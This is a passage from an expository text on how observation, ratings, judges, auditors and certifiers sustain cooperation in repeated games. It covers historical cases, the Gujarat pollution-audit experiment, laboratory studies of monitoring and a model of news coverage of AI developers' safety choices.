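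Buyers who see a top rating don't know whether ten or ten thousand good signals lie behind it, so they never become so certain about the seller that the next signal stops mattering. The site can lower the rating of even a long-established seller after bad news. The effect depends on buyers being unsure at first whether the seller is ordinary. Ekmekci shows that if they know the seller is ordinary, censoring information in this game cannot improve the payoffs players can attain.

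A rating that motivates a firm well may describe it less precisely than the full record would. Chaigneau and Sahuguet make the related point that using information to value a firm can conflict with using it to influence decisions inside the firm.

A record that shows only recent conduct also preserves some incentives, but it lets firms exploit their customers repeatedly. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, which Wolitzky summarizes, customers decide how far to trust a firm after seeing its conduct in the last K rounds. The more they trust it, the more the firm can gain by exploiting them. An ordinary firm that has behaved well for K rounds always exploits its customers as much as it can. Their trust then falls and recovers gradually, just fast enough to leave the firm indifferent between exploiting them again and waiting. Once the bad round drops off the record, the firm exploits them again,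 and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Customers know this but still trust a clean record to some extent, because a committed firm would have one too.

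## Third-party observers and why they should be believed

The auction site, the public judge and the trade association in the earlier examples all reported whatever they saw. A real observer has costs to cover and an income to protect, so it may do better by not monitoring or by lying. This makes the observer a player in the game too, and others have reason to believe its reports only if honesty is in its interest.

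Observation can involve looking at what a firm did, judging whether it was a full test, publishing the answer and punishing a firm that cheated. Each of these tasks can fail because of a different incentive. Looking takes time and money, while most of the benefit goes to others. A judge may want bribes or repeat business from the firm. A publisher may earn more by withholding part of what it knows. Punishing a cheat may mean turning down a profitable deal.

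### A judge with no power to collect

Merchants in medieval Europe settled disputes under a private code called the law merchant. Its judges could rule against a merchant who had already gone home but could not seize the merchant's goods. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model to explain why anyone would obey such a judge.

In the model, each trader meets a new stranger in every round and plays a prisoner's dilemma. No two traders ever meet twice, and a trader's conduct cannot affect later partners even indirectly, so without a judge everyone always cheats. With a judge, each round has five steps:

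1. **Query.** Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who asked.
2. **Trade.** If both asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
3. **Complaint.** A trader whose partner cheated can complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only after having made a query.
4. **Judgment.** The judge establishes what happened, without error, and awards an honest victim damages of J.
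5. **Payment.** The cheat can pay or refuse. If the cheat refuses, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on record for good.

The size of the damages has to satisfy three conditions. They must be at least g, or cheating would still pay. They must be at least C, or victims would not bother to complain and the judge would never hear of the offence. But they cannot exceed the value of all future trade, or the cheat would refuse to pay and leave. An honest trader earns 1 − Q per round, so if paying damages costs the cheat no more than the victim receives, the conditions are

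**δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of g and C.**

With g = 0.5, Q = 0.1 and C = 0.3, damages of 0.5 are enough, and traders need a δ of at least 0.36. If complaining cost 2, damages would also have to be 2, and the required δ would rise to 0.69. When complaints are cheap, the threshold is g/(g + 1 − Q), which is the formula for missed defections with 1 − Q in place of p. Traders therefore need the same δ when a query costs a tenth of the profit as when an inspector misses one defection in ten.

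Traders have more reason to skip the query than any other step, because skipping it saves Q and no later partner will find out. Yet cheats fear a bad record only because others check records, so each trader who checks provides a public good. The judge solves this problem by refusing to hear complaints from traders who made no query, which leaves them unprotected, so their partners will cheat them.

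If the conditions hold, nobody cheats, so the judge has no cases to decide and the traders pay only the query cost, Q. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half the value of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. A discount factor δ of 0.9 is still enough to keep the traders honest.

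### When the judge is dishonest

The judge in this model earns a fee from each query, and could try to extort more by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest trader who doesn't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which the trader refuses, because traders expect a judge who has extracted one bribe to demand another in every later round, leaving them with nothing.

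A trader who pays the bribe therefore has no future earnings worth protecting, and does best to cheat the current partner as well. In the example, doing both earns 1.4 minus the bribe. A trader who refuses misses one trade and then earns 0.9 in every later round. Refusing is better, however small the bribe, if δ is at least 0.61. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee, because the trader makes no query that round. The prospect of repeat business keeps the judge honest, as it does the traders.

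This reasoning doesn't cover a trader who has an unpaid judgment and pays the judge to conceal it. The trader can then cheat the next partner and share the proceeds with the judge, and the victim may never learn that the judge lied. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of bribery to prevent, and they left it unsolved.

They took much of their inspiration from the Champagne fairs, the center of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that the judges there had plenty of power. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also take cases to town or church courts, which gave each court a reason to be impartial. The wardens did threaten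 exclusion too. In the 1280s, after a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs, they threatened to bar every citizen of Artois. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a judge can manage without force, although the model's logic doesn't depend on them.

### News passed among traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than the goods had fetched and keep the difference. Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the traders prevented this through a "coalition" whose members hired only one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. They learned of misconduct from one another through business and social ties. Cheating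 a known cheat did not count as an offence, much as under the standing rules for indirect reciprocity.

Greif's model also explains why merchants would punish an agent who had cheated somebody else. An agent with a clean record can expect further work from other members and risks losing it by cheating, so modest pay is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has no such work to lose and would need higher pay. Merchants therefore prefer to hire agents with clean records, even if they care nothing for the victim.

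The evidence comes from letters and other papers that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) first presents the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. After word spread that Abūn had embezzled another Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him. Abūn cursed the person who had written to a colleague about the affair based on hearsay. According to the historian Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. Merchants had acted quickly on the gossip, and the damage lasted after he was cleared.

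Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject the idea that the traders formed a coalition. They point out that the traders used Jewish courts, Muslim courts and the sultan's officials, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many business associations were formal partnerships with legal terms, and the traders also formed associations with outsiders. In the published version of the article, they accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, but they find that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

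Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. In his view, the question is whether courts could make a distant agent's promise credible. He counted only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts, and none in a Muslim court, among all the secondary sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. They had argued that the surviving papers are too selective a sample for such counts to mean much. Even the interpretation of the Abūn case depends partly on the word *majlis*, which Edwards and Ogilvie take to mean a court of law and Greif takes to mean a gathering place.

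Both sides accept that traders went to court and could lose business if they had a bad name among their associates. They disagree about whether courts or reputation mattered more, and about how closed the group was. Greif himself writes that courts made misconduct public and helped to define it. The Maghribi case is therefore reasonable evidence that gossip can support trade, but weak evidence that it can do so without an official body to establish the facts.

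### What a certifier chooses to publish

An observer can be truthful and still tell buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri studied this problem in 1999 with a model of a certifier that can test any product, never lies, and announces in advance what it will charge and reveal.

Suppose a product's value to buyers is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. A product with a negative value does harm. Only the seller knows the value, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. They won't buy an uncertified product, because they expect it to be worth nothing or less.

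If the certifier publishes the exact value, a seller gains from certification only when the product is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 0.5. A quarter of the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns 0.125 per seller in the market.

Now suppose the certifier reveals only whether a product is worth at least zero. Half the products pass, and they are worth 0.5 on average, so each sells for 0.5. The certifier can charge a fee of 0.5, or slightly less, and every seller with a passing product will pay it because they would otherwise sell nothing. It now earns 0.25 per seller, which is twice as much as before and the entire gain from trade. A lower pass mark would reduce the price of certified products, and a higher one would reduce the number of sellers who pay.

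The certifier profits from vagueness because sellers of barely acceptable products pay the same high fee as sellers of excellent ones. Lizzeri found that in a wide range of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard. If every product is worth something to buyers, the certifier may reveal nothing. Quality is fixed in this example, but if firms could choose it, a pass mark would give them no reason to exceed the minimum.

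Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can instead lead them to reveal everything they know. If a rival offered exact reports for 0.1, the seller of a product worth 1 would keep 0.9 instead of nothing. The best sellers would switch, which would lower the average value of the products that still carried only a pass mark, and more sellers would then follow. But Lizzeri assumed that certifiers always tell the truth. If they can lie and sellers choose among them, they may compete by being lenient.

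### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

This happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the pollution readings to the regulator. The rules limited how many plants a team could audit and for how many consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

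Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, auditors could hardly have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

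- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

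Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had no warning, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what came out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the legal limit according to auditors, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
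| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

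The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

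Accurate reports changed behavior where somebody was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases in which pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases in which it was up to one and a half times the limit.

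### Why the reform works as a package

Every plant in the reformed group got every part of the reform, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some of them to fail alone. A simple inequality shows why. Let B be what an auditor gains from a false report, including the cost saved by not measuring and the plant's future custom. Let r be the chance that a back-check exposes the report, and D what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays when

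**r × D ≥ B.**

Random assignment and fixed fees lower B, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Back-checks raise r. Higher pay and the accuracy bonus raise D, since an auditor with a good income has more to lose. But if r is zero, raising D has no effect, and auditors can keep the extra money and still file false reports. If plants still choose their auditors, B may be too large for occasional back-checks to deter false reports. At a back-check rate of 20%, the loss D would have to be at least five times the gain B to deter them, even if back-checks exposed every false report they covered.

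Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, but not at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus began for all the reformed plants at once, and something else may have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for environmental audits in Gujarat in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

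### Who checks the checkers?

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. A second layer of inspectors could watch the colleges, but somebody would then have to watch the inspectors. This chain of oversight can end with people who would themselves lose something if the system failed.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky study why enforcers would punish a cheat. Their enforcers can hurt a cheat directly, but doing so takes effort. They do it because they benefit from other people's cooperation, and everyone would stop cooperating if an enforcer let a cheat go. When enforcers can punish effectively, the best arrangement is for them to punish a cheat once, as hard as they are willing to, while everyone else keeps cooperating.

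If ordinary people also punished a cheat by withholding cooperation for a while, they would weaken the enforcer's motive to punish. Suppose an enforcer with a δ of 0.9 gains 0.2 in each round that the firms cooperate. If failing to punish would end cooperation for good, the enforcer will give up as much as 1.8 to punish a cheat. If the firms would stop cooperating for the next five rounds whether or not the enforcer punished, the enforcer has less to protect and will give up at most 1.06. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the community should join in only when the enforcers' own punishments are too weak.

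### The cost of watching

In all these arrangements, someone has to pay for the observation. Suppose ten firms would each gain 0.1 per round from an inspection that costs 0.3. Together they would gain 1, but no firm would pay for it alone, so they face a second prisoner's dilemma over the inspection meant to solve the first. The law merchant addressed this by letting only those who had paid for a query bring a complaint. Gujarat's central pool avoided the problem only during the experiment, because the researchers raised the money.

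Even two firms can have trouble paying for inspections. If both have a δ of 0.9 and a check always reveals a cut test, each needs to check the other in only about one round in 18 to deter cheating. But a firm gains nothing from checking if it is certain its rival is testing in full. If it stops and the rival realizes this, the rival can cheat without being caught.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a decision to check less often. In its model, each check on whether a partner cooperated lowers the player's payoff. Tit-for-tat checks every round. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat, checks only occasionally once the partner has cooperated often enough, and returns to tit-for-tat after catching a defection.

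In the testing game, suppose a check costs 0.1 and the game lasts 50 rounds. Checking every round costs 5. A firm that checks in each of the first three rounds, and in one round out of four after that, spends about 1.5. A rival that waits until it is trusted and then cheats goes uncaught for about four rounds, earning 6 in total. It could have earned 47 over the remaining rounds by continuing to cooperate.

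In Perret and colleagues' model, players copy the strategies of whoever is earning more. When checking reduces a player's payoff, trusting strategies increase cooperation most in games with a strong temptation to defect. They also help when players sometimes defect by mistake, because a trusting player overlooks many of the mistakes that would set off retaliation under tit-for-tat.

### Journalists as observers

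In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues apply similar reasoning to news about AI companies. Developers choose whether to make their product safe, which costs more. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow a news outlet's recommendations. Some outlets investigate and are usually right, but their readers bear the cost. Others are free, but their recommendations are no more accurate than a coin toss.

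Suppose that a developer earns 1 from each user who adopts its product and that safety costs it 0.2 per user. The better outlet is right 90% of the time, so its readers adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If all other users adopt every product, safety pays when at least a quarter of users read the outlet. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, every user would have to read it. If it were right less often than that, safety wouldn't pay even if every user read it.

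Users also have to find the news worth paying for. Suppose a safe product gains them 1, an unsafe one loses them 1.5, and the news costs 0.1. Reading the news is then better than adopting every product only if more than about 14% of products are unsafe, or 28% if the news costs 0.3. When nearly all products are safe, users stop reading, and developers can neglect safety again until reading becomes worthwhile. Users who never read the news also benefit from the caution that readers force on developers, without paying for it.

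In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, the shares of readers, of users who adopt everything, and of safe developers kept rising and falling in this kind of cycle. Cooperation collapsed when the news was too unreliable, or when either investigation or safety cost too much. The payoffs also allow a market in which nobody adopts anything and no developer makes its product safe, since a safe product would have no users.

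The outlets in this model have a fixed accuracy and gain nothing from flattering coverage. An outlet that relied on developers for advertising or access would have much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

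## Experiments on whether observation increases cooperation

The models predict that people will defect less when others can see defection and respond to it. Laboratory experimenters can test this directly, because they set the payoffs and decide what each participant sees. They create a discount factor, δ, by ending the game at random. If another round follows with probability 0.9, δ is 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds on average. Field researchers have less control, but they study people with real customers and neighbours.

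### Partners who see each other imperfectly

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping average payoffs the same. At New York University, 206 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with δ = 0.9 and a temptation g of 0.36. Each participant played a series of games under only one kind of monitoring, with a new partner for each game.

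Under perfect monitoring, participants saw what their partner had done. In the other two treatments, they saw a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both partners saw both signals, and under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other. Payoffs depended on a participant's own choice and the signal about the partner, so nobody could learn more from their earnings than from the signal.

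| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation by people who had just cooperated and seen a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session, when participants had some experience. Noise did not reduce cooperation. Over all rounds, participants cooperated significantly more under public monitoring than under perfect monitoring, and the cooperation rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either.

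The result for private monitoring is the most surprising, because the private signals were independent given the players' actions, and in that case permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Other equilibria allow some cooperation, but players have to randomize in a finely adjusted way. Participants seem to have cooperated using simpler strategies. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of them kept a running count of good and bad signals and cooperated as long as the count was not negative.

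Leniency, meaning that a player does not start a punishment after a single bad signal, makes sense here because two players who always cooperate will still see at least one bad signal in 19% of rounds under public monitoring. If they played grim trigger, their average payoff would be only 0.37, compared with 1 for unbroken cooperation. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that the change in strategies limits how much noise reduces efficiency.

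The experiment was a fairly easy test of cooperation under noise, because a bad signal was nine times as likely after a defection as after cooperation. The difference in the share of lenient strategies between perfect and private monitoring could be due to chance (p = 0.13). However, participants with a clean history reacted significantly more harshly to a first bad signal when they knew it was accurate. Other experiments have found mixed effects of noise on cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues cite one in which a little noise increased cooperation and an earlier one of their own in which cooperation fell steadily as noise increased. Matsushima and Toyama varied the noise under private monitoring and found more cooperation when the signals were more accurate.

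### Strangers with and without labels

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people cooperate when their partner keeps changing. They put 160 students at Purdue University into groups of four. In every round, a computer randomly split each group into two pairs, which played a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1/3 and δ = 0.95. The groups differed in what their members could see and do.

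| What participants could see or do | Cooperation | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| See the current partner's action | 59.5% | 60% |
| See everyone's actions, without labels | 58.6% | 59% |
| See the current partner's action and fine the partner | 74.2% | 65% |
| See everyone's actions, labelled by player | 81.5% | 82% |

The first row reports a test of contagion, which can sustain full cooperation in these groups if δ is at least 0.44. Participants cooperated in well over half of their choices, and more often in later games than in earlier ones.

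Publishing everyone's actions without identifying the players made no difference to cooperation. In theory it should have made cooperation easier, because the whole group can punish a defection in the next round instead of punishment spreading gradually by contagion, and this lowers the required δ to 0.25. But participants who learned that somebody had defected could only respond by defecting against whomever they met next, and most were reluctant to punish indiscriminately.

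Labels raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, which fits the theory of attribution, but they seem to have worked mainly by letting victims recognize the people who had cheated them. Camera and Casari estimate that a partner's defection lowered the victim's later chance of cooperating with that partner by about 36 points, while a defection anywhere in the group lowered cooperation by about 12. The average participant tended to ignore how the current partner had treated others. In a group of four, any two people meet in one round out of three, so personal retaliation can do much to discourage defection without help from bystanders.

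The option to fine also increased cooperation, although a player who cares only about money would never use it. A participant could pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner, and 58% of those who had cooperated with a defector did so. Those who imposed a fine cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had not fined the defector. Fining a defector apparently made people less likely to defect against the next partner. But fines reduce both players' earnings, so groups with this option achieved much less of the possible gain than groups with labels.

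These comparisons rest on only 40 people per treatment. Each person belonged to five groups in turn, and the statistical tests treat the groups as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

### Why a similar experiment found almost no cooperation

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, asked nearly the same question and got a very different answer. Their 344 participants at the University of Pittsburgh mostly played in groups of 14, with g = 1 and δ = 0.9. Some kept the same partner throughout a game, while others played a random member of the group in each round.

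People with a fixed partner cooperated 55% of the time, rising from 46% in the first half of a session to 63% in the second. With random partners, they cooperated 7.5% of the time, falling from 10.5% to 4.5%. Contagion could have sustained cooperation with these payoffs in groups of up to 30. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to random partners partway through a session, cooperation collapsed immediately. It recovered just as quickly when they switched other groups from random to fixed partners.

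Information about strangers did little to raise cooperation. In one version, participants learned what their new partner had done in the previous round. In another, they learned the average payoff in the partner's previous match, which showed whether both, one or neither of the pair had cooperated. Cooperation averaged less than 20% in both versions, and only the payoff information produced a statistically significant increase over no information.

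Many of the people who defected were willing to cooperate if enough others did. Duffy and Ochs asked 42 participants how many of the other 13 people in the room would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Two thirds named a number, typically around eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. In the single round that followed, only 26% cooperated, which was fewer than most of those who named a number had required.

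Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap of 52 percentage points between 7.5% and the 59.5% that Camera and Casari found with unlabelled strangers:

- **Payoffs and patience.** In Camera and Casari's game, a cheat gained one third of what mutual cooperation paid in a round and could expect 19 more rounds. In Duffy and Ochs's game, a cheat gained three times as much and could expect nine more. The future value of full cooperation was therefore 57 times the temptation in one experiment and nine times in the other.
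- **Group size.** When Camera and Casari ran their own game with groups of 14, cooperation fell to 23.6%. This accounts for about 36 of the 52 points. But Duffy and Ochs also tried groups of six, which cooperated only 15% of the time, a rate not significantly different from that of the larger groups.
- **Experience.** Camera and Casari's groups of 14 played only one game, whereas Duffy and Ochs's participants played several and cooperated less as they went on.

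Small groups alone do not seem to be enough to sustain cooperation, since groups of six did badly when the temptation to defect was high. The payoffs cannot be the whole explanation either, because cooperation fell sharply in large groups even when the temptation was low. Nobody has varied these influences one at a time across the two designs to separate their effects. Martinez-Martinez and Normann found a similar effect of group size in prisoner's dilemmas with more than two players, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others will do.

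The theory of records may also explain why information had so little effect in Pittsburgh. The temptation g and the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector were both 1. At these values, Heller and Mohlin's conditions for cooperation narrowly fail, both for records of a player's own actions (g < ℓ) and for records of whether both sides cooperated (g < (1 + ℓ)/2). Camera and Casari's labelled records showed what everyone had done and to whom, and g and ℓ were both 1/3. Those values easily satisfy the second condition, which applies to records of both sides' actions.

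Most of these participants were students, who may be unusually cooperative. Bigoni, Camera and Casari found that clerical workers cooperated less than students in their experiment on cooperation among strangers.

### Giving to people with a good record

A player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be punishing the partner or simply taking more money. In the helping game only one person chooses, so experimenters can see directly whether people reward a good record. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, used this game to test image scoring. Their 79 participants could give money to others who could never return it. Those who received help had higher image scores than those whom donors refused.

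In *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, Russell and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 participants in six groups of ten. They adjusted each score for the average in the same group and round. The adjusted scores averaged 0.92 for people who received a donation and −0.46 for people who did not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). They did not reproduce a secondary finding, that less generous people are choosier about whom they help. They also list nine earlier studies that repeated the experiment with changes and got the same main result, although the original researchers co-wrote five of them.

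The replication alone is not especially strong evidence. When Russell and colleagues analyzed the individual decisions differently, the result was significant only if they used adjusted scores and left out the participants who always gave or never gave. A participant's final score also had no significant relation to their earnings, which depended mostly on how often the computer happened to pick them as a recipient.

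Both experiments show that donors pay attention to records, but not that records make people more generous, because neither had a comparison group that played without visible scores. In 2002, Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck came closer to testing that effect, with 114 students at the University of Hamburg in groups of six.

Students played two games in groups of six. In the public goods game, each could pay DM 2.50 into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six. A contributor got back only DM 0.83 of their own payment, so contributing cost DM 1.67 whatever the others did. In the helping game, a donor could give up DM 2.50 so that another player received DM 4. The students used made-up names throughout, and everyone could see the choices made under each name in both games.

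Ten groups alternated between a public goods game and a helping game for 16 rounds. Their contributions to the pool started high and did not decline significantly. Nine other groups played eight rounds of the public goods game and then eight of the helping game. Their contributions fell over the first eight rounds, although everyone could see who was contributing. In the alternating groups, students were significantly more likely to refuse help to someone who had just refused to contribute. Withholding help saved the donor money, so this punishment cost nothing.

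All the groups then played four more rounds of the public goods game. The experimenters told about half of them that the helping game would not return. Contributions declined in those groups and held steady in the others. Choices were equally visible in all the groups, which differed only in whether anyone might still act on what they saw. Each condition had only four or five groups, but the differences were large (p = 0.002 after alternating games and p = 0.0003 after separate blocks). This is the clearest laboratory evidence here that people respond to the consequences of observation, and that being seen is not enough by itself.

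### Names on a sign-up sheet

Yoeli, Rand and colleagues studied this question outside the laboratory in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013). They worked with a California utility company that was recruiting customers for a scheme to prevent blackouts. Households benefit from a reliable supply even if they do not take part, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others.

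Researchers posted sign-up sheets where neighbours could see them. Some sheets asked residents for their names, and others asked only for a number that did not identify them. Among 2,413 people, participation was three times as high when others could see who had signed up. The effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment the company had previously offered.

If concern for reputation explained the effect of visibility, the effect should have been largest where many neighbours would see the sheet and where people expected to stay. According to Time's *Reputation vs. Cash Rewards*, the researchers therefore compared apartment buildings, where the sheets hung in common areas, with row houses, where fewer neighbours would see a name. They also compared owners with renters, who move more often. Yoeli and colleagues report that the evidence supports the reputation explanation.

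In an earlier trial, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, none of the trends in Yoeli's preliminary results was statistically significant, though sign-up seemed to work well in apartment buildings when names were visible. The message encouraging people to join appeared to backfire on the anonymous sheets.

Signing up is unusually easy to observe because a name on the sheet identifies the person without error, appears immediately, and doesn't require anyone to pay for an inspection. The experiment therefore suggests what observation can achieve under nearly ideal conditions. It also measured whether people joined a scheme, which is easier to check than whether a firm carried out every step of a safety test.

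### Ratings that buyers were afraid to leave

A rating site depends on customers' reports, but customers may have reasons to keep quiet. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale. A seller who received a negative rating could give one in return, so a dissatisfied buyer risked their own reputation by telling the truth. The buyer also received no damages for speaking up, unlike a victim in the law merchant model.

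In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied the effect using a separate set of buyer ratings introduced in 2007. Sellers could not tell who had left these ratings, so fear of retaliation should not have distorted them much before or after the change. The ratings improved after the change, and sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues therefore concluded that the improvement came from existing sellers treating buyers better rather than from bad sellers leaving.

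This is evidence that the same sellers behave better when customers can report on them safely. It is weaker than a randomized trial because the rule changed for the whole site at once, and other changes at eBay could have affected buyers' satisfaction. The case is still useful because the rule changed the risk of reporting transactions but not the number that buyers could observe.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

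In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection grade. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Their study became a standard example of how publishing information can make firms behave better.

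In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the finding on illness with more hospital data and with records of diseases that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness there was unusually high at first and fell as the outbreak passed. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent benefit. The fall in hospital admissions is therefore not good evidence that the grades worked.

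Inspection scores may have risen because restaurants became cleaner, or because inspectors became more generous once a few points could decide whether a restaurant got the top grade. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since the inspectors who give the scores also decide the grades. The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits could distinguish real improvement from generous reporting because independent engineers measured the pollution again.

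### When observation helps a cartel

Publishing prices seems to have made firms in the Danish ready-mixed concrete market cooperate at their customers' expense. Producers often gave individual buyers confidential discounts, so their rivals could not easily tell what they charged. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began to collect and publish the actual prices that individual firms charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped buyers would compare prices and competition would increase.

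Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that average prices for the published grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither a stronger economy nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. In their view, publication had reduced price competition among the producers.

George Stigler's account of secret price cutting would predict this. A firm that undercuts its rivals in private may win a customer without provoking a response. Once the authority published prices, the producers could see any price cut and which firm had made it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it rests on ruling out other causes of a single price rise, but the rise is large and the timing fits.

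Concrete buyers received the same information as the producers, and the authority expected them to use it to bargain for lower prices. But the producers could use it to keep one another's prices high, and this effect seems to have been stronger. Whether publication helps the public therefore depends on which side can make better use of it.

### How much difference observation makes

These studies do not support a single estimate of the effect of observation. In Camera and Casari's groups, publishing actions without labels did not increase cooperation, while adding labels increased it by 23 percentage points. Showing strangers their partner's previous action had little effect in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, where cheating was more profitable and the groups were larger. Making names visible tripled participation in the blackout scheme, but this ratio is not directly comparable with the laboratory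 figures because tripling a low rate can still leave most people out.

The differences fit the theory fairly well. Extra information helped most when it identified individuals and when the people who saw it could respond without losing much themselves. Noise did less damage than in the strictest models, as long as partners met repeatedly and most signals were correct. The evidence that strangers will punish someone for cheating another person is more mixed. People reliably favoured recipients with good records in helping games, but in Camera and Casari's labelled groups they responded much more to how a partner had treated them.

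In all the laboratory experiments, the computer also recorded every choice, and nobody could delay, alter or withhold the record. Participants could cheat one another, but they could not hide it from the system that produced the signals. Such concealment is a common problem outside the laboratory. For example, a firm that keeps its own test records can hide evidence that it cheated.

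## Why reputation fails when AI companies' evaluation timelines are hidden

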